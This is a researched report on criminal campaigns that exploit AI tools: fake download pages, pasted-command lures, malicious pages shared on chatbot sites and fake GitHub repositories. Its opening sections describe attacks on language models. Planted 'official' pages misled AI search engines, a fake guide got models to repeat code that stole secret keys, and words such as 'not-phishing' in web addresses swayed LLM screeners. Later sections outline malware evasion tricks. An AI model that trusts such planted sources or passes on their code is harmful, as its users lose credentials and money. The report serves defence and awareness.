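Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested seven AI search engines, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok. They took 100 websites that security databases listed as harmful, had a language model extract five keywords from each, and used the keywords as queries. A third of the answers cited a harmful site in the text. About a quarter did so without a warning or a pointer to the genuine site, and the researchers classed these answers as high risk. High-risk answers per 100 queries ranged from 10 for the Chinese assistant Doubao to 41 for Grok.

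Luo and colleagues then rewrote the keywords as ordinary questions and concluded that these generally gave safer results. That was true of ChatGPT Search, where high-risk answers fell from 12 to 5. But across all seven services the total fell only from 169 to 165 out of 700, because Grok, Doubao and Kimi got worse. These figures do not measure the risk of an everyday search, because the researchers built every query from the text of a harmful page, which made the queries match those pages unusually well.

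Their second experiment is closer to the situation after an AI launch, when a name is new and the web has little about it. They invented a subject, checked that search engines returned nothing for it, and put up a small "official" website. About three weeks later they published an imitation under the same name with a different ending. The imitation reused the text and pictures, added "(Official Website)" to its title, and carried a notice that it was the only reliable source and that the original should not be trusted. To find out which site an answer relied on, the researchers changed some facts on the imitation. For example, it listed an invented species as critically endangered, while the original listed it as of least concern.

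They then questioned Perplexity using eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All eight identified the imitation as the official site and warned against the real one. Six used only the imitation's content, and the other two used both sites. The researchers had done nothing to raise either site's search ranking.

The result is striking but narrow. All eight models ran on Perplexity, which supplied them with web pages, so these were hardly eight independent tests. The researchers did not try an imitation without the notice, so it is unclear whether the notice, the title or something else about the page misled the models. Unlike an invented subject, a real company also has an established website and press coverage. The experiment is more relevant to a small project that has just changed its name, such as OpenClaw in January 2026, than to a new model from OpenAI.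 Companies have also since replaced the models tested.

In a companion test, the researchers published fake instructions for an invented cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that sent the user's secret key to the site's owner. All eight models repeated the code without a warning. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier real case in which a developer lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code from ChatGPT that sent his private key to a fake site.

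An obvious remedy is to check every source before it reaches the answer, but such checks can also flag harmless sites. The researchers built a tool that dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers, but it also labelled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious, and a search engine with that error rate would not keep many users.

A web address can also mislead a language model. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) studied how models decide whether an address deserves a security alert when the address contains a claim about its own safety. They made addresses from misspelled versions of 64 brands and added a denial such as "not-phishing", an endorsement such as "official", or a neutral term of the same length, such as "not-archived". The neutral terms separate the effect of the claim from the effect of a longer name. Five openly available models made 622,080 judgments.

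In one setting, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90.2% of the addresses with neutral words but only 44.8% of those with words denying any danger, although the prompt included the brand's real address for comparison. Endorsements could instead raise the rate. When the prompt gave no brand or real address, the same model flagged 98.0% of the names with words like "official", compared with 32.3% of the neutral names. Neither kind of claim made much difference to the results of Google's Gemma 3 27B when the prompt included the real address. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model and the wording of the prompt.

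The word "official" appeared in the title of a page that eight models trusted, but it made another model more suspicious when it was in a web address. The tasks may explain the difference, since Chiba and colleagues asked their models to look for impostors, whereas the search engine only had to answer a question. The models in the study saw no web pages, and nobody had registered the addresses, so the study does not measure how often a real attack would succeed. It does show that companies that use a language model to screen addresses should test how it handles words like "official".

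### Verified advertisers

Google and Meta both rely on identity checks to keep criminals from buying ads. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, 98% of the ads seen in Australia in 2025 came from verified advertisers. Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%, according to VCPost's *Meta Launches Major AI Crackdown on Facebook, Instagram Scams* (2026). Because that target is a share of revenue rather than of ads, Meta could meet it while leaving many small advertisers unverified.

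The advertiser behind the 400 ads in the fake Atlas campaign had passed Google's identity check, which establishes who holds an account but not whether the holder has any right to offer OpenAI's software. Graphika thinks that scammers use verified accounts to look credible.

Verifying advertisers can give investigators somewhere to start. In the Claude plugins case, Google's public record of advertisers listed a company in Bulgaria. But such a record can identify the wrong people, because a hijacked account has already been verified under its owner's name. AdGuard found several advertiser names behind the pages on claude.ai, so closing one account would not have ended that campaign.

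A stricter rule might let only a brand's owner, or advertisers the owner has approved, advertise downloads under the brand's name. This would probably have stopped the fake Atlas ads. It would not have stopped the Homebrew ads if platforms enforced it by checking that the address shown in the ad matched the brand, because those ads showed Anthropic's own address.

### Removing ads

According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. The report attributes 602 million of these ads, and 4 million of the 24.9 million advertiser accounts Google suspended, to scams. The 99% is a share of the ads that Google caught, so it doesn't show how many malicious ads went undetected. The breakdown also has no separate category for ads that lead to malware or for ads for fake AI products.

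Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, an article in the online advertising trade publication PPC Land. Google attributes the fall in 2025 to greater precision, saying that its AI model Gemini helps it judge advertisers' intent better, and reports 80% fewer mistaken suspensions. But for fewer mistakes alone to account for the drop of 14.3 million, nearly half of the 2024 suspensions would have had to be wrong. Criminals may also have opened fewer accounts, or Google may have caught fewer of them.

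By the end of 2025, Google was also checking most of its standard search ads when advertisers submitted them. This works well when the ad's text reveals the scam, but less well when the text is harmless and the danger is on a page that can change after approval or look different to a reviewer. Duncan was still finding fake Claude pages through Google ads nearly five months later.

Meta removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, according to Cyber Security News, 92% of them proactively. That leaves nearly 13 million that it did not remove proactively. Meta is also developing AI that detects cloaking. It sent cease-and-desist letters to eight marketing consultants who had advertised their ability to get around its enforcement, which is evidence of a market for such evasion.

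Meta's earlier work on AI-themed malware shows how criminals respond when a platform does act. In the spring of 2023, Meta blocked more than 1,000 links to ChatGPT-themed malware and shared them with other companies. Some of the operators then moved their files to smaller services such as Buy Me a Coffee, a site where fans give money to creators. The operation behind the NodeStealer malware stopped, at least for a while. Meta detected NodeStealer within two weeks of its release and asked the companies that hosted it and sold its web addresses to shut it down. Meta then saw no new samples between 27 February and its report that May.

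Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mostly covers the first half of 2026, draws a gloomier lesson from several kinds of crime, concluding that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Its overview of fraud cases covers gift-card scams and fake charities but no counterfeit AI products, so it doesn't update the 2023 figures. One case may still be relevant. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, and thinks somebody was storing them until they looked old enough to use. The Estonian company with no business may also have been useful because of its apparent age.

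### Lawsuits and legal duties

In November 2023, Google sued people who had advertised downloads of Bard, its chatbot at the time, which was free and needed no download. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* says the downloads contained malware that took over victims' social media accounts, and that Google had already requested about 300 takedowns since April. The ads ran on Facebook, and ChannelE2E reports that Google argued they were more convincing because it was advertising Bard there too. Google asked the court to stop the defendants from setting up similar domains and to let it have U.S. domain registrars disable them.

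It is unclear whether the suit achieved this. In September 2024 Google won a companion case, about fraudulent copyright complaints, by default judgment, which courts grant when defendants do not defend themselves (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Ten months is also slow against a campaign like UNC6032's, which ran its first ads within days of registering domains. An order against domains would not affect pages on Google Sites, GitLab or claude.ai, which need no new domain. Meta has since sued scam advertisers in China and Vietnam, and may struggle to enforce any judgment it wins.

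Governments can also put pressure on the platforms, which have known addresses and money. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, partly over scam ads. According to OECD's *Meta Sued Over AI-Driven Scam Ads and Child Safety Failures* (2025), the territory alleges that Meta's systems for blocking such ads are not effective enough. The allegation concerns scam ads in general, but if courts accepted it, a platform could have to pay for ads it failed to stop. It would then have a stronger reason to scrutinise an advertiser that has no employees and runs 400 ads for another company's browser.

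The disclosure rules under the Digital Services Act are more modest, since they require platforms to publish what they have shown people. Even so, they led to the best measurement of any campaign in this section, because they let Mandiant count the audience of UNC6032's ads in the EU. For the rest of the world, Mandiant had only LinkedIn's rough ranges.

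## Fake download pages and pasted commands

Malicious ads and search results usually lead to a page that offers either a file to download or a command to paste. In both cases the visitor has to start the program, but a pasted command avoids several warnings that a downloaded file can set off.

### One fake page for Windows and Mac

In late May 2026, people looking for ChatGPT could end up on a close copy of OpenAI's download page. *Fake ChatGPT download site infects Windows and Mac users with malware* (2026), by the security firm Malwarebytes, describes the copy's OpenAI-style branding, familiar marketing text and separate buttons for Windows and Mac. The page can't have been hard to make, since genuine AI download pages contain little besides a logo and a large button.

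Two details made the page more convincing. Its address ended in .app, and browsers open such addresses only over an encrypted connection, so visitors saw the usual padlock. A padlock means that outsiders can't read the traffic between the browser and the site, but it doesn't show who runs the site. The page also offered a Chrome extension through a link to a legitimate listing, according to Cyber Security News' *Weaponized ChatGPT Download Site Delivers Malware Via Sponsored Search Results*. Anyone who tried that link first would have had a good reason to trust the other buttons, and Evalian, a security firm that investigated the site, thinks the criminals included it to build trust.

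The Windows button delivered a loader that the criminals had built from free tools used by thousands of legitimate programs. When the victim opened it, a CAPTCHA appeared. The loader then started PowerShell, the command tool built into Windows, and passed it instructions directly, without saving them in a file that antivirus software could scan. Only nine of 69 antivirus engines flagged the installer when Malwarebytes checked.

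The Mac button delivered Odyssey, a variant of an infostealer called Atomic Stealer or AMOS. Odyssey needs the user's login password, and if it can't get in silently, it asks for the password in a window that looks like a Mac system message. It checks the password immediately, so entering a wrong one doesn't close the window.

After copying the victim's data, Odyssey also tries to replace the apps for Ledger and Trezor devices with altered copies. These devices keep the keys to a person's cryptocurrency off the computer, so a thief who has copied every file on it may still be unable to take the money. An altered app gives the thief another chance, because the owner may later type the recovery phrase into it.

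Malwarebytes estimates that setting up the Windows half of the operation could have cost under $100, while Odyssey reportedly rents for about $3,000 a month. The company concludes that the criminals expected to earn much more from each Mac victim. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies on a reported price, and nobody has published how many people installed either version.

The site was also hard to investigate. Maharaj's *LLMShare* (2026), a report for Push Security, found that an automated scanning service received a bland page about a virtual-reality company from the same address. This is cloaking again, now aimed at security scanners. The site was still online when Moonlock published *Fake ChatGPT site unleashes the dangerous Odyssey Stealer*, after Malwarebytes had issued its warning.

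### Why a pasted command gets through

When a browser saves a program from the internet, it attaches a label that records where the file came from. Windows and macOS use this label to decide whether to warn the user before the program first runs. When the user runs a pasted command instead, the computer's command tool fetches the program, usually without adding a label, so the warning may never appear. Sometimes the command loads a script straight into memory, so there is no program file to label.

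The manual step also defeats automated analysis, much as the "Continue" box did in the fake Windows plugin, because a scanner will not normally open another program and paste something into it. Hackread's *Fake Anthropic Sites Deliver Fileless Infostealer to Claude Code Users* describes a fake Anthropic page that sent visitors to the Windows Run box, a small window for starting programs. The pasted command fetched a valid MP3, complete with cover art, that also contained a malicious script, so a security tool that checked only the file type would have classified it as music.

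Most people find a request to paste a command odd, which is why many of these lures present it as a security check. Programmers need less persuading because they often install software by pasting commands.

### An installation that works

Threat-intelligence company EclecticIQ's *SEO poisoning campaign leverages Gemini and Claude Code impersonation to deliver infostealer* (2026) describes a campaign that exploited this habit with fake installation pages for Claude Code and for Gemini CLI, Google's equivalent. The criminals were active by early March 2026, and on 30 March they registered two more web addresses for the Claude Code version. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Gemini and Claude Code Sites Spread Infostealers Through SEO Poisoning*, an independent researcher publicly flagged the Gemini page on 21 April. The campaign therefore ran for about six weeks before the first public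 warning.

The command on the Gemini page fetched a short script that loaded an infostealer into memory in a hidden window while it installed the real Gemini CLI from the official source in a visible one. The victim saw ordinary progress bars and ended up with a working tool. EclecticIQ found that the infostealer had finished collecting the data and sending it away by the time the victim began to use the tool.

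These victims got the program they wanted, so they had less reason to be suspicious than someone who opens a fake installer and sees nothing happen.

To avoid detection, the infostealer disabled the Windows feature that logs PowerShell activity and the one that lets antivirus software inspect scripts as they run before it collected any data. Thousands of lines of meaningless code hid its working parts. It also checked for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers often use to test malware.

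EclecticIQ traced more than 30 related web addresses. Some imitated AI tools, and others imitated the password manager KeePassXC, the cryptocurrency Monero, and Node.js, software that many programming tools need. The fake Node.js page told visitors to install it through Chocolatey, a program that installs other programs on Windows. The real Node.js project also offers that option, but the command on the fake page pointed to an imitation of Chocolatey's address with a different ending. A programmer who read the command before pasting it would have seen two familiar names and probably noticed nothing wrong.

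The report says that the campaign mostly targeted the United States and Britain, citing some addresses that ended in .co.uk, .us.com or .us.org. But among the addresses it lists, only the imitations of Monero and KeePassXC have those endings. The Gemini and Claude Code pages used .com and .co.com, which don't point to any country, so the evidence for a national focus is thin, especially for the AI lures. The security firm Rapid7 found a small group of attacks with a fake Claude installer among its customers in both the EU and the United States.

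### Lures on the AI companies' own websites

Chatbot companies let users publish what they make, including conversations, small web pages and custom GPTs, on the companies' own domains. This gives criminals free hosting on sites their victims already trust.

The first cases used shared chatbot conversations. *The AI Attack Surface*, by Huntress, a security firm that monitors businesses' computers, describes a Mac user who searched in December 2025 for a way to clear disk space. Conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok websites appeared high in the results. Attackers had led each chatbot to give a harmful "fix" and then published the exchange with the share button. The commands in the fix installed AMOS. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as a guide to installing OpenAI's Atlas browser.

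The Huntress case prompted researchers at the security firm Eye Security to ask whether criminals could host a phishing page in ChatGPT's canvas, a feature that displays working web pages. They knew of no real case at the time. By late May 2026, criminals were doing something very similar. Maharaj found a page on ChatGPT's website that looked like a notice from OpenAI, with a message that the service was temporarily unavailable because of high traffic and a button to download the desktop app to continue. The button led to the fake download site with the Windows and Mac payloads.

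The false outage notice gave people a reason to install something. Many of those who reached it had searched for "chatgpt" or a misspelling such as "chatgot", and probably wanted only to open the website.

Criminals used Claude in much the same way. Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* follows one campaign from 8 April to 14 June 2026. The criminals began with fake pages on GitLab and on 6 May moved to shared conversations on claude.ai, which they disguised as installation guides from "Apple Support" with a command for Mac users to paste. The command installed an infostealer called MacSync unless the computer had a Russian keyboard setting, possibly because the criminals wanted to avoid victims in their own region.

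Trend Micro calls the move to claude.ai a significant escalation and writes of more than 2,000 victims, but it counted visits, which fell after the move. There were about 68 visits a day in the campaign's first four weeks, about 33 a day from 6 to 14 May, and about 13 a day from 21 May to 14 June. Trend Micro sees only part of the traffic, the criminals may have bought fewer ads, and a larger share of visitors may have pasted the command. Still, the figures can't show that the trusted address brought in more victims.

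The case with the clearest damage involved an *Artifact*, a document or small app that Claude creates and its user can publish. On 21 and 22 July 2026, a Bing ad for the Claude desktop app led to an Artifact that imitated Anthropic's download page. The download came from an outside address and installed SectopRAT, which lets an attacker control the computer remotely. Huntress found infections at 29 organisations. According to TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*, the page had drawn more than 7,000 views. These figures don't give an infection rate, because Huntress sees only the companies it monitors.

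The fake model "Plus 5.6", which appeared in September 2026, also relied on a false outage. According to *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (Zorz, 2026), people who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw a paid link to the fake model. When they tried to use it, it replied that the service was unavailable and sent them to a "Backup Domain" on Google Sites, which held the fake security check that led to the pasted command.

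Huntress dealt with at least 40 incidents involving this Google Sites page, but could confirm a custom GPT as the route in only two. The other victims may have taken the same route without leaving evidence, or found the page some other way, so the trick with the fake model may account for only a small part of the campaign.

### Why checking the address fails, and what the companies did

A web address identifies the site that delivers a page. On most company websites, the company also wrote the page, so people have learned to assume that the site's owner is the author. On a chatbot site, the author can be someone else. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, anyone with the address can view a shared conversation.

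Filters that rely on a domain's reputation have the same problem, and few businesses could block chatgpt.com or claude.ai without annoying their staff. If somebody blocks the outside page that holds the malware, the criminals can replace it and keep the trusted page that leads to it.

Anthropic and OpenAI removed lures after researchers reported them. Anthropic had taken down the July Artifact by 22 July, the day after the first infections. After Trend Micro's report, it banned the accounts behind the shared conversations, disabled the conversations and said it was adding protections to the sharing feature. OpenAI removed the first "Plus 5.6", but the criminals soon made a second, which was still online on 29 September, although it no longer led to the fake check. Maharaj does not mention any response from OpenAI to the false outage notice.

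Removing pages one at a time does little to hinder the criminals. In the last phase of the campaign that Trend Micro followed, they used at least 61 shared conversations for 337 visits, or five or six each. A Turkish security engineer had already described the trick publicly on 10 May, according to Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026), but new conversations kept appearing for another month. After Anthropic removed the July Artifact, Huntress continued to see infections from the same download address through August.

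The companies also label user-made pages. Every public Artifact carries the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified". The notice is accurate, but a visitor who believes that Anthropic made the page may not understand it. The July page received more than 7,000 views while displaying the notice.

Trend Micro suggests that Anthropic look for shared conversations that contain commands or download instructions and receive visitors from paid ads. Checking only the content would flag many innocent programmers, who often discuss commands. Checking for ad traffic is much more useful, since ordinary users have little reason to advertise a chat. Anthropic could probably do this already, because the links in this campaign carried Google's advertising tags, which a website can read when a visitor arrives.

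### What the malware takes and how fast

Infostealers usually start with the browser. Odyssey copies saved passwords and cookies from 14 browsers, along with the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. It also takes Telegram sessions, data from 16 cryptocurrency wallet folders, and documents that look like wallet keys or password databases. MacSync takes much the same and adds the keys that programmers use to log in to servers and cloud services.

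The infostealer in EclecticIQ's report targeted people's work accounts. It collected cookies and other login data from Slack, Microsoft Teams, Zoom and Notion. It also took passwords that Windows had stored for remote connections and the files used to connect a computer to a company's private network.

EclecticIQ claims more in its summary than its detailed findings support. It warns that victims lose credentials for the systems that automatically build and publish software, but its inventory of stolen data doesn't include such credentials. It also warns about documents in cloud storage, but the inventory shows that the program listed the synced folders without copying their contents.

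None of these reports gives the length of the theft. The best indication is EclecticIQ's finding that it ended before the genuine tool had finished installing. Cyber Security News reports that MacSync sends the stolen data in 10-megabyte pieces and then deletes the evidence. Citing Moonlock Lab, it also reports that the infostealer behind a fake guide published as a Claude Artifact in February 2026 would try up to eight times if an upload failed. A victim who becomes suspicious an hour later will probably find nothing unusual on the computer.

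Deleting the program is not enough, because the stolen cookies and passwords still work. Malwarebytes advises victims to use a different, clean device to sign out of important accounts everywhere and then change their passwords, starting with email. Signing out matters because a new password does not always end a session the thief has copied. Victims should also replace any access keys, move their cryptocurrency, and reinstall the operating system. Mac users should not open a Ledger or Trezor app before reinstalling.

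The attackers may not stop after the first theft. EclecticIQ found no sign that the infostealer in the Gemini campaign could survive a restart, but the program could receive further instructions while it ran. Its server could send a new program to one chosen victim, so the criminals could look through the stolen data and then target an employer that interested them. SectopRAT and the program behind "Plus 5.6" give attackers continuing control of the computer.

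### Checks that still work, and where they fail

The safest way to get an AI tool is to type the company's address or use a saved bookmark, then follow the download link from the home page. This avoids the lookalike sites, ads and strangers' shared chats that appear in search results. However, newcomers to AI tools often don't know the address. Malwarebytes also complains that companies tend to bury the link to their desktop app in a menu, which is why people search for it. An ad blocker, which Huntress recommends, helps with paid results but would not have helped with the fake pages EclecticIQ reported or the disk-space chats, which reached people through unpaid results.

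Sophos advises businesses to install AI tools only from domains they have confirmed belong to the vendor. This is good advice if they check where the program comes from as well as the page. In the false outage and the July Artifact, the first page was on the AI company's site but the file came from somewhere else. Checking the address again at the moment of download would have exposed both scams.

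A pasted command is harder to check. The commands in the fake Claude guides were encoded, so readers could not see where they led. Trend Micro treats unreadable text in a command as a warning sign. That sign would have helped readers spot these lures, but not the fake Chocolatey address, which was readable.

User-made pages usually have some sign that they are not official. The false ChatGPT notice had buttons labelled "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT" at the top, which no real outage message would have. Shared Claude conversations have "/share/" in the address. These signs help only people who already know what they mean, and companies can change their page designs.

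The most common advice is never to paste a command from a web page. Zorz says that no legitimate website will ever ask for this, and ITPro's *Developers warned to avoid 'early-access' Google Gemini tools* repeats a similar rule from NordVPN. This is wrong as a general rule, because Anthropic's own instructions for Claude Code tell users to paste a command, and programmers who notice this may stop believing the warning. A narrower and more accurate rule is that no security check, error message or outage notice needs the visitor to paste a command. Following it would have protected people from "Plus 5.6", but it doesn't protect them from a fake installation guide.

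For installation guides, Trend Micro recommends official package managers, programs that fetch software by name from a central catalogue. They remove the need to trust a web page if the user types the right name. Google's package is called google/gemini-cli, and ITPro reports on a planned imitation that replaced "google" with "gemini". Package managers don't help someone who hasn't installed one yet, and criminals have imitated the installation pages of both Homebrew and Chocolatey.

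Antivirus software is worth having, but it is a poor test of whether a new file is safe, as the nine detections out of 69 suggest. Watching what a program does can work better. Rapid7 caught the fake Claude installer with rules about suspicious behaviour, when the campaign had attracted little notice elsewhere. The Gemini victims had a tool that ran properly after installation, so a working tool does not show that a download was safe.

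Employers can switch off the Run box for staff who don't need it and limit what PowerShell can do. EclecticIQ says that a restricted PowerShell mode would have blocked most of the methods its infostealer used to steal credentials. These limits are hardest to apply to programmers, who need command tools for their work. EclecticIQ also recommends physical security keys, which make passwords much harder to phish but don't stop a thief from using a cookie copied after the login. To reduce that risk, it suggests making login tokens expire quickly, so that a stolen one is useful for less time.

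## Fake code repositories for new models and leaked code

Programmers who want to try a new AI tool often skip the maker's website and look for it on GitHub, where many AI developers publish their software. Criminals publish fake repositories there, with the same domain, layout and download buttons as the genuine ones.

### What a stranger sees on GitHub

GitHub keeps each project in a *repository*, a folder of files with a record of every change and who made it. Visitors see the owner's name at the top of the page, then the files and a README, where the owner describes the project. The owner can be one person or an *organisation*, a type of account that companies use for their official projects. Anyone can create an organisation in a few minutes and give it any name that is not already taken.

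The page also shows how many *stars* and *forks* the repository has, which people read as signs of quality. Stars work like bookmarks or recommendations, and forks are copies that other users have made under their own accounts. Both counts are easy to fake. Check Point Research investigated a criminal whose repositories, including one with 146 stars, seem to have become popular through networks of controlled accounts that star and fork on demand. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that GitHub accounts promoting supposed game cheats had exchanged roughly 340,000 stars.

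Most of the damage happens through the *releases* page. A repository mainly holds source code, which many visitors can't turn into a working program, so owners can attach finished programs to this page for download. Nothing on the page guarantees that an attached program was built from the repository's code, so even a cautious programmer who reads all the code and finds nothing wrong may then run an unrelated file.

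### The fake DeepSeek V4, hour by hour

DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Within hours, someone with a throwaway account started building a counterfeit on GitHub. Microsoft later found that this person took about 45 minutes to create an organisation called DeepSeek-V4, a repository with nearly the same name, and a release to hold the downloads. The page displayed DeepSeek's whale logo, copied from one of the company's genuine repositories, and V4's real test scores against models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, copied from the official announcement.

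The release offered two compressed archives of 102 megabytes each, named after the "pro" and "flash" versions of the model. A visitor had to download one, unpack it and open the program inside, a loader that installed an infostealer called Vidar. The first victim downloaded the loader about four hours later. Microsoft thinks the operator was following a rehearsed routine, which seems plausible given how much was in place after 45 minutes.

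The operator then kept changing the malware. Microsoft found at least three versions of the archives in three days, all under the same file names. Antivirus products recognise known malicious files partly by their fingerprints, which change with each new version, while the page looks the same to visitors.

After four days the repository had 91 stars and 27 forks. Microsoft could not tell how many came from real people. On the same day, 28 April, it ran five searches that someone looking for the model might try:

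| Search engine | Search | Where the fake appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | DeepSeek-V4 installer | The only result |
| GitHub | DeepSeek V4 install | The only result |
| GitHub | DeepSeek V4 | Second of 169 results |
| Bing | Deepseek v4 weights github | First, above the official page on Hugging Face |
| Google | DeepSeek v4 weights github | The fake and two of its forks held three of the top four places |

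Four of the five searches were worded in a way that favoured the fake, because they were for an installer or a GitHub page, and DeepSeek had published neither an installer nor a V4 repository on GitHub. Microsoft does not give Google's or Bing's results for plain "DeepSeek V4", which more people would probably type. The GitHub search for "DeepSeek V4" is more worrying, because the fake came second among 169 results even though the wording did not favour it.

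A closer look would have shown that the page was fake. The repository had a README, a licence, the file aimed at AI search engines and two nearly empty folders, but no model code. A single author had made all nine changes in one burst on 24 April. The README and the repository's settings listed different software licences. The download was also too small to contain one of DeepSeek's large models, which take up hundreds of gigabytes, although an honest installer could have fetched the model afterwards.

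Some of these signs would not have helped on the first day. A genuine repository for a model released that morning might also have one author and a short history, and few people compare licences. The missing code was a better clue, and checking whether DeepSeek's own website linked to the repository would have been better still.

Microsoft told GitHub about the fake, and GitHub removed the organisation, the repository and the operator's account. The company gives no date for the removal, but its searches show the page was still up on the fourth day. Microsoft also doesn't say what happened to the two forks that Google ranked highly, which were under other accounts.

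### The Claude Code leak as bait

Three weeks earlier, criminals had done much the same with leaked source code. Anthropic was distributing Claude Code through npm, a registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. On 31 March 2026 it published a version that contained a *source map*, a debugging file that links the compressed code users run to the original, readable code. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, Anthropic's build tool creates source maps by default, and nobody had set the package to leave them out. The map exposed about 512,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files.

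Security researcher Chaofan Shou posted about the leak on the social network X, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. According to the security firm Zscaler, some copies gained more than 84,000 stars. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent copyright notices to sites hosting the copies, but hundreds of public repositories still had the code.

Criminals put a malicious "leaked Claude Code" repository online within 24 hours. Its README advertised a working version with the paid business features unlocked and no message limit, and Zscaler found it near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The download installed Vidar and a second program called GhostSocks, which lets the criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer. When they log in to a stolen account this way, the login comes from the victim's usual connection, so the bank or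 email provider is less likely to flag it as suspicious.

Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) reports that on 7 April the repository had 838 stars, 1,060 forks and 533 downloads of the current archive. The criminals had already replaced two earlier archives, whose download counts were lost, so the total must be higher than 533. Some of those downloads may have been by security researchers collecting samples.

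A repository with more forks than stars would normally look suspicious. Security Boulevard's *Latest OpenClaw Security Risk* gives OpenClaw over 250,000 stars and about 48,000 forks, a ratio of roughly five to one. One of the most copied repositories of the leaked code had 82,000 forks, almost as many as its stars, but this does not prove that the criminals inflated the count, because people were rushing to save the code before Anthropic's notices removed it.

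Trend Micro also scanned GitHub for repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak. It found 104 and confirmed malware in two. The scan may have missed malware in others, but most people who published something about the leak were apparently just sharing or discussing it.

The usual advice to check that the publisher is genuine doesn't help much here, because people who download leaked code already know that Anthropic did not publish it. People looking for a free copy of a paid model have also already accepted an unofficial source. Some victims may be too embarrassed to report what happened.

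### OpenClaw and the rotating names

Fake OpenClaw installers were on GitHub by 2 February 2026, three days after the project took that name. Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* describes a customer who searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows" and followed the AI-written suggestion at the top to a GitHub organisation called "openclaw-installer". Most of the code in its repository was genuine code from an unrelated project by the internet company Cloudflare, but the program on the releases page installed infostealers and GhostSocks. Mac users got a command to paste, which fetched AMOS, an infostealer that criminals had also spread through shared chatbot conversations.

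The account was created in September 2025 but did nothing in public until 30 January, when it advertised another repository on the real OpenClaw project's discussion page. A member of the project closed the post as spam. The account's picture came from an unrelated X user with nearly 200,000 followers.

Huntress concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's AI answer, but it didn't test this. The GitHub organisation's name also closely matched the customer's search, which could explain the result just as well.

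The fake versions of OpenClaw, Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 probably came from the same operation. Microsoft found the DeepSeek loader under the names of many other AI products. Trend Micro identified 38 archives posing as more than 25 brands, all containing the same program, usually named TradeAI.exe. The program in the fake OpenClaw installer originally had that name too. AI tools were the largest group of names, but they also included a YouTube downloader, a voice changer, a program for 3D printers and a tool for unlocking iPhones.

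Shared malware is weak evidence of a single group, because criminals sell and rent their programs to each other. Arctic Wolf's *Malicious GitHub Campaign* makes this point about a different infostealer spread through GitHub. Shared infrastructure is better evidence. Netskope's *OpenClaw's Hologram* (2026) analyses a later wave of fake OpenClaw installers, which used a new GitHub organisation created on 9 March. The malware in this wave and in the Claude Code lure got instructions from the same page on a public text-sharing site, and only someone who controlled that page could change those instructions. One supplier could still be running the page for several customers, but a single operation is the simpler explanation.

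That operation also responded to publicity by improving its malware, which within eleven weeks of Huntress' report had gained several new ways to avoid detection, according to Netskope. The malware did nothing until the mouse moved, which also helped it evade automated scanners. Netskope thinks the program inside the archive was deliberately made large, at 130 megabytes, because some antivirus products skip very large files and some analysis services won't accept them. The DeepSeek archives were probably large for the same reason.

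In May, criminals used fake GitHub repositories for DeepSeek TUI, a genuine coding tool for DeepSeek's models, to spread malware linked to the OpenClaw campaign, according to VPNCentral's *Fake DeepSeek TUI GitHub Repositories Push Rust Malware at Developers*.

### Other groups with the same idea

The fake "Claude Opus 5 Free Desktop" repository used a different infostealer, called RevStealer. *RevStealer Is Built to Be Silent* (Uzan, 31 August 2026) describes how it worked. When a victim ran the program, no window opened. It checked the computer's memory, processor and graphics hardware for signs of a researcher's test machine, then copied data from browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. It sent out the data as it collected it, then deleted itself. If its main server was down, it looked up a replacement address on a public blockchain, where no hosting company can remove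 the address.

Only one of 66 antivirus engines flagged the file when Help Net Security reported on it. According to SC Media, one victim wrote on a forum that their Microsoft and Electronic Arts accounts were taken over within hours. Uzan concludes that software that responds only after detecting malware will always be too late for a theft this quick. His employer, Morphisec, sells an alternative to such software, but a program that steals everything in one burst and then deletes itself does leave little time for a response.

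Most of the evidence about RevStealer's other victims concerns gamers. Elastic's *REVSTEALER ramps up* reports about 4,700 samples submitted to VirusTotal over a year and at least 17 YouTube channels that promoted two related game-cheat sites. The group used Claude's name as another lure for free downloads.

In May 2026, Malwarebytes found another campaign that used YouTube, in which criminals sent people from hacked channels to repositories on GitHub and SourceForge, an older code-hosting site. Help Net Security's *Fake ChatGPT and Claude installers on GitHub are dropping Deno RAT malware* (2026) reports that the videos had more than 50,000 views. The same criminals also offered fake copies of music software such as Ableton Live. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reports that another set of fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads, which appeared on GitHub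 in October, was built around signed files.

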